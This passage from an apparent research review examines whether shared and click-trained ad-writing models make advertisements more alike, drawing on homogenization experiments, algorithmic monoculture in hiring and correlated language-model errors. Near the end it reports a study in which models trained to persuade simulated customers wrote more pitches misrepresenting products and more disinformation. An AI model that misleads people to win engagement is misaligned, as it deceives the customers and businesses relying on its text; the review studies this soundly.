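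Alibaba may already have the data for a much better test of whether click training reduces variety. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* describes a model trained to write product titles for the company's shopping platform. The paper measures variety only among the candidate titles collected before click training, which varied because each imitated a different example. It reports no diversity score for the trained model, which writes one title per product.

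To test clicks, however, they chose a million products that each had a title written by a person, and had several models, only some of them trained on clicks, write a title for each one. Titles from the best click-trained model had a click-through rate 4.76 percent higher than the human titles, while titles from the model given only simple instructions had a rate 9.83 percent lower.

Alibaba could use the same titles to measure how similar different products' titles are to one another. It could compare the click-trained titles with the human ones and with those from the model before click training, using the same products for all three. Ideally, the products would be of the same kind but from different merchants, since one merchant might deliberately give all its products similar titles.

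Meta has also collected texts that could be compared for similarity, but has not reported how similar they are. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) trained a model on past experiments to rank a writing model's drafts, then asked the writing model to revise the best draft in light of the ranking. The writing model's weights did not change. In a test of 50 versions of a promotional email, people opened the best AI-refined version 45.1 percent more often than the best one written by a person.

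In that test, the ranking model had learned only from the advertiser's own past experiments. Lee and colleagues note that combining many advertisers' data would make the rankings less noisy but might bias them, and they leave comparing the two approaches to future work. A ranking model trained on pooled data might also steer different businesses toward the same framing.

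## Do people who use the same model produce more similar work?

People who use the same model usually produce more similar work, but the effect is modest and depends on the task and the model. The evidence comes from experiments with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, not models trained on clicks or sales. But these experiments compared the finished work of different people, which the developers of the click-trained systems did not do.

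The question in its present form comes from a few small experiments in 2023 and 2024, which used models that companies have since replaced. The experiments differ in ways that matter for an advertising tool, especially in how much each user could tell the model.

### Stories from a shared request

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, collected eight-sentence stories from 293 people in Britain. Each person wrote about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. People couldn't paste the ideas into their stories. About 88 percent of those who could request an idea did so.

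Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help. The table shows how the two groups with AI ideas differed from the group without them:

| Measure | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

"Usefulness" here means how well the story suited young readers and whether it could become a published book. Most of the improvement was among people who had scored low on a creativity test. With up to five ideas from the model, their stories were rated close to those of the most creative writers, who gained little from the ideas.

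The similarity score is the cosine between a story's embedding and the average embedding of the other stories in its group, multiplied by 100. An increase of 0.87 is about a tenth of the range of scores among the unaided stories, which was 8.1 points. Extra ideas did little to prevent the convergence, since the difference between 0.87 and 0.72 is small enough to be due to chance. Liu and Shu re-analyzed the data and also found an increase in similarity with raw embeddings, but they found a decrease when they adjusted the embeddings in one common way.

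Stories also resembled the AI ideas that inspired them. As a baseline, Doshi and Hauser compared each story written without AI help to a random AI idea on the same topic, which the writer had never seen. The average similarity was 82.9. Stories by people with access to AI ideas scored about 4 points higher.

Writers could not choose what to ask GPT-4. Each click of the button sent the same one-sentence request for a story summary, with only the topic changed. Two people writing about the jungle therefore sent identical prompts, and only random sampling could make the ideas they received differ. A follow-up, *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation*, traces the loss of variety to design choices in the experiment. For the follow-up, researchers generated 300 plots using ten different AI personas instead of repeating one request.

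Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the model but the range of stories narrows for everyone. They and their co-authors later described the same pattern across several studies in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The dilemma depends on readers caring about the range of stories. Each rater judged six stories, one at a time, so the scores don't show how much a reader would mind reading the same plot again.

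### Essays with two kinds of model

Sharing a model might not be enough to make people's work more similar. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* tested this with both a base model, GPT-3, and the feedback-trained InstructGPT. In each session, one of 38 hired freelance writers wrote three essays of around 300 words on different topics, one alone and one with each model. This produced 100 essays per condition, ten on each of ten topics.

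Writers could press a key to see five possible continuations of their essay, then accept one, edit it or ignore them all. Each person had already written something, so the model had different text to work from for each of them, unlike with the button for story ideas.

| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text written by the model | – | 36% | 32% |
| Suggestions accepted | – | 71% | 70% |
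| Similarity of essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were unique | 79% | 78% | 74% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written with GPT-3 or alone. Essays written with GPT-3 did not differ significantly in similarity from those people wrote alone. The share in the last row depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but InstructGPT had the lowest share at all four thresholds the researchers tried.

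People used the two models about equally, so the difference probably came from the suggestions. InstructGPT's five suggestions in a list overlapped more with each other than GPT-3's did (0.20 against 0.11). The sentences people wrote themselves repeated common phrases no more often with a model than without one. This suggests that the essays became more similar mainly because people inserted similar text, rather than because they began to write like the model.

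That makes feedback training a likely cause, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The version of InstructGPT in the experiment was also built on a newer base model than the version of GPT-3, so some of the difference could come from the newer model's earlier training. The comparison also can't show how large the effect of training on clicks would be.

### Lists of ideas and cultural styles

*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models* (2024) found that different people's ideas were less distinct when they used ChatGPT than when they used a creativity tool without AI. Each of the 36 participants did two idea-generation tasks with ChatGPT and two with the other tool, producing 1,271 ideas. Any creativity aid might make people think alike, but participants had one in both conditions, so that alone can't explain the difference. The experiment doesn't show whether ChatGPT users' ideas were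 more alike than those of people working without an aid.

Convergence can also harm some users more than others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, 118 people from India and the United States wrote about culturally specific subjects, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved Indian participants toward Western styles, and Americans gained more efficiency. An advertiser with an unusual voice could likewise lose much more of what sets its advertisements apart by accepting the model's wording than one that already writes much as the model does.

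### The size of the effect across studies

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. They found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. The effect held up in sensitivity analyses, and publication bias didn't explain it.

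An effect of a third of a standard deviation means that, about 59 percent of the time, a randomly chosen piece of work made with AI will be more similar to the rest of its group than a randomly chosen piece made without AI is to its own. This assumes that similarity scores in both groups follow bell curves with equal spread. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

A single experiment would need about 140 independent pieces of work in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of this size. The essay experiment had 100 per group, so its null result for GPT-3 doesn't rule out a small increase in similarity. The GPT-3 group scored between the other two groups on both measures of variety in the table.

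An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found that working with AI had a much larger effect on the diversity of ideas, g = −0.86, where a negative number means less diversity. Since g is nearly the same as d, the same calculation implies that the AI-assisted piece would be the more typical one about 73 percent of the time.

The kind of task may explain part of the gap. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that de Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the experiments into divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art. The effect was strongest for idea generation, where people had to solve a defined problem such as improving public transport. It was weaker for divergent thinking, which includes listing unusual uses for a paperclip. They found no strong evidence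 that the effect differed among divergent thinking, writing and visual art.

Writing an advertisement is somewhat like solving the defined problems, because a plumber who wants calls from people with leaking pipes has less room for invention than someone thinking of uses for a paperclip. But all the participants in an idea-generation experiment work on the same problem, so the result is more relevant to two plumbers than to a plumber and a bookshop.

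In a few of the studies, people's work stayed more alike on new tasks after they had stopped using AI. In the essay experiment, by contrast, people's own sentences did not change, but that experiment examined single writing sessions, and habits could take longer to form. If the effect lasts, a business owner who has read hundreds of suggestions might write a typical advertisement even after switching the tool off. A platform that used the owner's later unaided writing as its baseline would then underestimate how much the tool had changed the owner's writing.

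De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that an effect too small to notice in one case can become important when many people use similar systems. This is true of the total number of near-copies. If one pair of advertisements in a thousand is nearly identical, an advertisement has about one near-copy among 1,000 others and about 1,000 among a million. But someone who scrolls past ten advertisements chosen at random has the same chance of seeing a repeat with either pool. That person's experience depends on how similar the average pair is, which adding more users doesn't necessarily raise.

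### When a model rewrites people's own text

AdLlama rewords text that the advertiser has already written, so experiments on rewriting are closer to what it does than experiments on story ideas or essay continuations, which add material to someone's work.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had three general-purpose models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro) rewrite texts from before ChatGPT, including 1,000 short stories from Reddit and 1,000 computer science abstracts. The instructions were neutral, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar.

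The researchers scored each text for the complexity of its writing, before and after rewriting. They report that the variance of the scores fell by 21 to 50 percent. Because variance uses squared distances from the average, the fall is smaller on the original scale, at about 11 to 29 percent in standard deviation.

The main results cover twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text. The variance fell significantly in ten. It also fell in Gemini's rephrased stories, but that drop could have been due to chance. When Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23 percent, an increase that was significant on one of the paper's two statistical checks and narrowly missed significance on the other. So even a request to fix grammar can narrow or widen the range of styles, depending on the model and the texts.

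The rewritten text seemed to keep the original meaning, with an embedding similarity above 0.95 between the two versions in 87 percent of cases. The encoder came from OpenAI, whose embeddings can also give fairly high scores to texts written independently. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, OpenAI embeddings gave an average similarity of 0.83 between stories written without AI help and AI ideas their writers had never seen. A rewrite that scores 0.95 could still change details that matter to an advertiser, such as turning "up to 20 percent off" into "20 percent off".

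Heavier use may affect meaning more. NBC News reported in *AI is changing the style and substance of human writing, study finds* that people who relied heavily on language models gave answers that differed significantly in meaning from those of people who used them less or not at all. This doesn't show that the heavy users' answers became more similar to each other, because they could have differed from the rest in different ways.

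Sourati and colleagues also tested whether rewriting hid writers' personal traits. They trained programs to predict traits such as age, gender and political affiliation from people's original writing, then applied them to the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points on average but generally stayed above chance. The score for predicting gender, for example, dropped from 0.69 to 0.62, where random guessing would give 0.50. With the rewritten texts, the programs more often misclassified writers as older, male or Democratic.

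If texts contain less information about who wrote them, they vary less from one user to another. But the test probably overstates the loss, because the programs were trained only on original texts. A program that identified younger writers by their slang might fail on a polished text even if other features still indicated their age. Training a new program on the rewritten texts would show how much information remained.

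In a separate analysis, the researchers looked for known links between traits and particular kinds of words. Some disappeared, including one between gender and negative emotion words. Others that they describe as weakened had barely changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, enough to make it statistically insignificant. The link between neuroticism and negative emotion words stayed as strong as before.

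These experiments suggest that a shared advertising tool is more likely to make ads similar in tone than in content. A bookshop whose owner writes in long, rambling sentences and a gym that uses three-word commands could both end up with moderately brisk ads, though one would still advertise books and the other gym memberships. How much this would matter depends on whether customers recognize a business by its voice.

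### Changes in published writing since ChatGPT

Sourati and colleagues used about 778,000 of their 880,000 texts in an analysis separate from the rewriting experiments. It covered writing that people published between 2018 and 2024, or 2023 for news articles. The researchers calculated how much writing complexity varied each month and looked for a change after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They also used a detector to estimate the share of texts written by AI, then tested whether that share helped predict later changes in variety.

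| Texts | Sudden drop at ChatGPT's release | Downward shift in the trend afterwards | AI share predicts later variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,238 computer science abstracts | No | Yes | Yes |
| 318,490 Reddit stories | No | Yes | Yes |
| 379,583 local news articles | Yes | Yes, but only just significant | No |

In all three cases, variety began to fall or fell faster after ChatGPT appeared. This fits the rewriting experiments but is weaker evidence that AI was the cause, because abstracts had been growing more uniform since before ChatGPT, and new writers or subjects could have affected any of the three sources. In their discussion, Sourati and colleagues describe an immediate sharp drop in variety at the launch, but only the news articles show one.

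The prediction tests are also weaker evidence than they seem. For Reddit and the news articles, the statistical model used the previous twenty months to predict each month, but the news data covered only 71 months. With so little independent information, the news test could easily have missed a real effect, so its null result isn't good evidence for the researchers' suggestion that editors may have protected the variety of news writing. The Reddit result is positive, but a model with that many terms can fit chance patterns, so the result needs confirmation from other data.

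Results from other field studies are mixed. According to Dolan, the real-world comparisons in de Rooij and Biskjaer's review showed a small but significant loss of variety. These included comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, but there were few of them, and the reviewers consider the conclusion tentative. By contrast, the Kaggle programs Burtch studied converged only in wording, and the apparent convergence on political Reddit forums was mostly due to comment length.

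Changes in wording and style have been easier to find in published work than changes in ideas, possibly because people mostly use models to polish what they have already decided to say. Measures of ideas are also less reliable, so they may miss a small change.

### A test on advertising ideas

In *Galton's Law of Mediocrity*, Keon, Karim and colleagues (2025) studied what general-purpose models do to advertising ideas when no advertiser is involved. They asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to shorten each of 1,045 original concepts by about 35, 70 and 95 percent, then expand the shortest versions back into full advertisements.

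One concept promoted car sensors by showing "tree people" who suddenly moved into view. A mild cut kept the metaphor, a moderate one weakened it, and the shortest version kept only the claim that the sensors detect what the driver can't see. Some loss is unsurprising when 95 percent of the text is cut, but the humor and imagery disappeared before the facts about the product.

When the models expanded the short versions, they used varied words but didn't recover what had made the originals distinctive. They came closer when the researchers gave them a few cues from each original, such as its metaphor or slogan, but still relied on familiar devices.

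This may be relevant to a business owner who types only "24-hour plumber, call now". The owner supplies the facts and the model generates the rest, much as in Keon and colleagues' expansion stage. If a plumber also mentions that a customer's parrot learned to imitate the dripping tap, and the model keeps that detail, the advertisement will include something that another plumber's is unlikely to contain.

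The test doesn't show that different advertisers would get similar results. Keon and colleagues say that the models converged, but they measured how similar each model's versions were to the originals. After the moderate cut, every model's average similarity was between 0.37 and 0.40. Two texts can be equally similar to an original and still be very different from each other.

### From shared assistants to click-trained tools

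The essay experiment suggests that how a model is trained can affect how similar its users' work becomes, so the average effect for general-purpose assistants isn't a reliable estimate for a click-trained tool like AdLlama. Click training could make ads more or less similar, depending on whether the reward model ranks framings the same way for every type of business.

Participants also had unusually similar tasks. Doshi and Hauser gave their writers three topics, and the essay writers had ten. Advertisers have different products, prices, customers and reasons for advertising, and can include all of this in their prompts. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how similar the ads would be for two bookshops announcing a sale than for a whole platform. Even the bookshops might differ, with one specializing in crime novels and the other in textbooks, and they could tell the model so.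 Two writers assigned a jungle story could not give GPT-4 comparable details.

Incentives also differ. Doshi and Hauser offered no bonus for a creative story, and their writers had little reason to worry about resembling one another. An advertiser has a reason to edit a bland suggestion, because it pays for each campaign and may lose sales if customers can't tell it from a competitor. But shop owners can't see what the tool has suggested to their rivals, so a sentence that many shops use can look original to each of them.

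The increase in similarity also depends heavily on how many advertisers use the model's text. In Doshi and Hauser's one-idea group, 82 of 100 writers took the idea, so both writers had seen one in about two thirds of possible pairs. Suppose that two texts become more alike only when both writers have used the model. If only 30 percent of bookshops' advertisements used its text, both would use it in just 9 percent of pairs, and the average increase in similarity would be less than a seventh of that in the experiment. At 90 percent use, 81 percent of pairs would be affected, and the increase would be larger than in the experiment. A platform that turns suggestions on by default could therefore make its advertisements much more alike without changing the model.

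## What goes wrong when everyone depends on the same model?

Most research on the harm from sharing a model concerns hiring, where employers use software to rank or screen applicants. Only some of the findings apply to advertising, because two bookshops can publish the same sentence, while two employers can't hire the same person.

### A better ranking that leads to worse hiring

The usual worry about monoculture comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock.

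In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm's ranking available to both. Both kinds of ranking contain random mistakes, but the algorithm makes fewer. Two human evaluators make their mistakes independently, while two firms that use the algorithm get the same list. A randomly chosen firm goes first and hires the top candidate on its list, and the other firm then hires the highest remaining candidate on its own list.

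One way the paper represents mistakes is the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed number. Suppose that this number is 2 for the algorithm and 1.85 for the human evaluators, so the algorithm is slightly more accurate, and that three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. (The figures are invented.) The average value of a firm's hire is then:

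| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.214 | 2.254 |
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 2.207 | 2.219 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. They then average 2.214, but they would have averaged 2.219 if both had kept their own evaluators.

The algorithm raises the average for whichever firm hires first from 2.39 to 2.43, but it lowers the average for the firm that hires second from 2.05 to 2.00. The second firm always gets the runner-up from a shared list, whereas with its own evaluator it often has a different first choice and gets that person, who is better on average than a runner-up. Sharing a list also means that both firms make the same mistakes. Neither firm hires the best candidate if the algorithm ranks that person last, which happens 14.3 percent of the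 time. With separate evaluators, both firms miss the best candidate 13.3 percent of the time, although each evaluator is less accurate than the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the human evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm that hires first is less accurate. The Mallows model always meets both conditions.

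The calculated losses are mostly small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average is about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another case, with three candidates and errors that follow a bell curve, sharing lowers the total by about 4 percent. Under a different standard model of ranking, sharing has no effect, and in one case with 15 candidates, the second firm does better using the same list as the first. An algorithm much more accurate than the evaluators beats them even when everyone uses it.

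Separate judgments can become much more valuable when there are many employers. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models employers whose estimates of each applicant contain independent errors. An applicant gets a job if at least one employer's estimate is high enough, so only the highest estimate matters. With enough employers, and if very large errors are rare, the highest estimate separates strong applicants from weak ones almost perfectly. When all employers share one estimate, adding employers doesn't reduce its errors. But applicants who succeed under a shared estimate get offers from every employer, so they can take the job they like best.

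### Counting the people everyone fails

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure how often every organization that uses an algorithm fails the same person. They call their measure outcome homogenization:

outcome homogenization = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

Here f₁ is the share of people whom the first system fails, f₂ the share whom the second fails, and so on. The denominator is the share whom all the systems would fail if their failures were independent. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, 0.8 percent of applicants are wrongly rejected by all three. If they use identical systems, all three reject the same 20 percent, and the ratio is 25.

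The ratio can be high even when few people fail everywhere. Three identical systems that each fail 2 percent of people have a ratio of 2,500, and 2 percent of people fail everywhere. Three independent systems that each fail 30 percent have a ratio of only 1 even though 2.7 percent of people fail everywhere, so a regulator who looked only at the ratio would prefer them to the identical systems.

The researchers tested whether sharing training data raises the ratio. Using loan and census records, they trained models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same people's records or each on a separate sample of the same size. Average error rates were nearly identical in the two settings, but sharing data generally made failures more homogeneous. In some cases it made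 little difference or had the opposite effect. In the census data, ratios for racial groups stayed near 1 while ratios for individuals were higher, so checking only group averages would have missed most of the problem.

Sharing a model had mixed effects. When the researchers trained models to recognize earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, those trained from scratch had more homogeneous failures than those built on a shared image model. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch had all learned quirks of the same photo collection. For text, failures were most homogeneous when the researchers left a shared language model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it. Failures were about as homogeneous when they retrained all the shared weights as when they retrained fewer than 0.1 percent of them, so the number of weights that systems share is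 a poor predictor of how often they fail together.

In those experiments, each task still had its own finished model, whereas AdLlama's users all share one.

### Evidence from real job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. The company pymetrics screened every application using the applicant's scores from online games. It usually built separate models for different employers, training each to recognize applicants who played like the employer's current staff.

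Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation from any of the models, as did 4 percent of those who applied for ten. On average, the models rejected 41.8 percent of applications. If each application had independently had that chance of rejection, the two figures would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. The observed rates were also significantly higher than the researchers' better baseline, which allows for differences between positions.

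Some of this gap would exist without a shared vendor, because unsuitable applicants do badly everywhere. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment looked independent, but its applicants were about equally appealing by design, so there were few weak ones for every company to reject. A better comparison would follow real applicants to employers that use unrelated screening systems.

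The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. They then simulated people applying more widely, to positions that shared some applicants with the ones they had actually chosen. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

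Sharing a hiring algorithm changes who finds work, but not necessarily how many people do. Peng and Garg point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, because an employer that can't get its first choice hires someone else.

### Why large numbers stop helping

With thousands of advertisers, a platform might expect good and bad days to average out. How well this works depends on how strongly the advertisers' failures are correlated. Suppose that every pair of users has the same correlation, ρ, which is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always fail together. If one user's failures have variance σ², then the share of N users who fail on a given day has variance:

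(σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For n independent users, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent users:

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Meta's trial had about 35,000 advertisers. If ρ were 0.01, they would count as only about 100 independent ones. Adding more advertisers would hardly raise that number, because it can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 100.

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice in a single pair of advertisements. If each advertisement fails one day in ten, knowing that the bookshop's has failed today raises the chance that the gym's has failed from 10 to 10.9 percent. But across the platform, the correlation would make the share of failures vary much more from day to day. If failures were independent, the share of advertisements failing on a given day would nearly always be between 9.7 and 10.3 percent. With a correlation of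 0.01, it would usually be between about 4 and 16 percent.

The effective number describes the size of these swings but not the risk of all the advertisements failing at once. A correlation of 0.01 could also mean that they all fail together about one day in 900 and fail independently the rest of the time. A platform could easily cope if 16 percent of its advertisements failed in a day, but it would be a disaster if all of them did. The value of 0.01 is only an illustration, since no published study appears to have measured ρ for a shared writing tool.

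### Different models with the same mistakes

A platform could try to reduce the correlation by giving its users several models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, show that this may help less than expected. They examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and asked how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer:

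| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes, and so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

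They also had 20 models rate résumés for simulated employers that were all filling the same job. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers using a random mix of models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

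Random choice may also be too low a baseline for the leaderboards, because some questions are hard for every model. When *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* accounted for each question's difficulty, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models shared would just make the question look hard. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated, and their similarity appeared only when the researchers added models from other companies.

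Advertising has a similar problem, because weak demand can make many advertisements fail at once. Bookshops' advertisements might all do badly in January, whether or not the shops share a writing tool. To find out how much more often advertisements fail together because of the tool, a platform would have to compare the tool's users with similar businesses that advertised in the same weeks without it.

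Correlated mistakes can also weaken automatic checks. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. The problem was often worse for models from the same company as the grader. A platform that used one language model to write advertisements and a similar one to look for false claims might miss many of those claims.

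### Several models trained on the same data

A platform might instead train several models itself. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how often k models trained on one dataset will all be wrong about the same case. That depends on what causes the mistake. A mistake caused by a random choice in training, such as the order of the examples, may disappear if the developers retrain with a different choice, but one caused by a gap in the data will appear in every model.

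For mistakes caused by random choices, they prove a limit that applies to replicable training methods. A replicable method that makes the same random choices will nearly always give the same answer about a case even if it learns from a new sample of data. Let s be the largest chance that the answer changes, and let q be the chance that a single model is wrong about the case, which must be below one half. With probability at least 1 − √s, the developers' dataset is one for which:

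chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √s)^k

If q is 0.1 and s is 0.01, the limit is 0.3^k, which is 0.24 percent for five models. This limit applies to at least 90 percent of the datasets the developers might have drawn.

Gaps in the data are harder to deal with. Suppose one advertiser in a thousand sells beekeeping equipment, and a platform trains its models on 1,000 advertisers chosen at random. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them sells it, in which case training more models on the same data won't help. To bring the chance down to 1 percent, the platform would need about 4.6 times as many advertisers. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems, the amount of data must grow in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable chance that all the models fail.

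They recommend training each model on a separate sample, unless a developer needs replicability for its own sake. That takes more data than training one model, but usually less than making a method replicable. Their results cover only yes-or-no predictions, and they leave text generation to future work.

AdLlama's training data also had gaps that collecting more data in the same way would not have filled. A shop whose texts never reached the minimum of 2,000 impressions contributed nothing to the reward model. If such shops need a different kind of advertisement, any reward model trained on those records would probably miss it.

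### Which failures apply to advertising

The loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model doesn't directly apply to advertising, because one bookshop can use the tool's best sentence without preventing another from using it. A similar loss could arise if sounding like their competitors hurts businesses, which depends on how they compete.

The main defense of shared algorithms in hiring doesn't carry over to shared language models either. If employers share an algorithm that overlooks the same people, they still have to fill their jobs, so they eventually hire lower-ranked candidates. But a business doesn't have to write for customers its language model has overlooked. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, illustrate the difference with film awards. Every jury can give its prize to the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without one. Hedden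 and Raghavan expect competition to limit this, since audiences would lose interest in identical ceremonies.

Hedden and Raghavan reject most objections to monoculture but take seriously one that applies to advertising. People who share all their information may stop exploring too soon. In their simplest model, people take turns choosing between two options with unknown success rates, and each person picks the one with the better record so far. If the better option happens to do badly early on, everyone abandons it, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. When separate groups keep separate records, it is more likely that at least one group will continue with the better option. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single shared record is more likely than separate records to leave people wrong about which option is better.

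Suppose that customers' stories are the best framing for bookshops, but that any one group of shops has a 20 percent chance of giving up on them because of an unlucky start. If all the shops share one record, there is a 20 percent chance that they all give up on stories. Splitting them into ten independent groups reduces that chance to about one in ten million. A platform can reduce the risk by deliberately testing framings that look worse, as most large platforms do to some extent. Shop owners who ignore the tool and write their own stories help too, as long as the platform learns from their results.

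A shared reward model could also give every user a tendency to make misleading claims. The closest evidence comes from El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, who trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales test, the models wrote pitches for electronics, and GPT-4o mini played the customers. One training method imitated the pitches that most customers preferred. The other also taught the model to predict the customers' comments. The researchers then had GPT-4o compare pitches for 1,024 new products with the products' real descriptions:

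| Share of pitches that misrepresented the product | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.91% | 2.28% |
| Imitation of preferred pitches | 1.43% | 2.41% |
| Customers' comments added | 1.27% | 2.60% |

The largest relative increase was 57 percent, but the increases amounted to only about one to five more misleading pitches out of 1,024, so chance could explain some of them. The changes in social media posts were larger but inconsistent. With the second method, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, while Llama's fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. Neither method included a KL penalty like AdLlama's, which might have limited the changes.

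More misleading claims don't necessarily mean correlated failures. If 35,000 businesses each published one advertisement from a tool with an error rate of 1.43 percent, about 500 would be misleading. Those 500 could be scattered at random, each with a different error. The failures would be correlated if an update raised the error rate for everyone, or if the tool added "clinically tested" to every pharmacy's advertisement. El and Zou did not measure whether the same false claims recurred.

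Evidence on other failures, such as the rise in visual errors after click training at Alibaba, is similarly incomplete. The harm to a platform would come from what businesses publish, but researchers have mostly studied what models produce:

| Possible failure | What researchers have observed | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading claim | Somewhat more misleading pitches after training on simulated customers | Many businesses publish the same false claim |
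| A broken rule | A lower combined score for relevance, accuracy and legal risk in Baidu's search ads | One unlawful phrase spreads across many trades |
| A neglected audience | Groups of shoppers with opposite preferences, hidden by the overall click-through rate | Many businesses lose the same customers |

Businesses can stop some of these failures by checking the text before they publish it. A plumber will notice if the text mentions a 24-hour service that the business doesn't offer. But the plumber probably won't know that a claim about water quality is unlawful, and neither will most other plumbers, so they may all miss the same claim.

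Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm makes all the decisions. Similarly, a platform that discovered a false claim could correct one writing model instead of contacting thousands of copywriters, though it would still have to find the advertisements already running.

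## Do competition and retraining reduce the sameness or increase it?

A tool that makes advertisements alike at first may not keep doing so. Businesses competing for attention have a reason to sound different, which in theory makes their advertisements less alike, though still more alike than would be best for the businesses as a group. When platforms retrain their models on newer results, the sameness can increase or decrease, depending largely on whether the new data still include advertisements unlike the ones the model usually writes.

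### A game in which copying is costly

Raghavan models producers who all use one AI tool to make content. There are many possible types of content, and type k has a value d_k, which a producer earns in full if nobody else makes it. If C_k producers make the same type, each of them earns:

d_k / C_k^γ

The exponent γ (gamma) sets how much a producer's earnings fall when others make the same type. If γ is 0, they don't fall, and if γ is 1, the producers of that type split its value equally. If γ is infinite, a producer earns nothing when anyone else makes the same type, as in Scattergories.

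Each producer chooses how often the tool produces each type, for example by rewording the prompt or changing the temperature, but can't pick a type directly or change the order in which the tool ranks the types. If the tool ranks discounts above stories, no producer can get stories more often than discounts. This fixed ranking is how the model represents sharing a tool.

Raghavan works through a case with two producers, two types worth 3 and 2, and a γ of 1. The table adds what each producer would earn on average:

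| How often each producer makes the better type | Average earnings each | Chance that both make the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.5 | 100% |
| 80% of the time (where competition leads) | 1.8 | 68% |
| 60% of the time (best for both together) | 1.9 | 52% |

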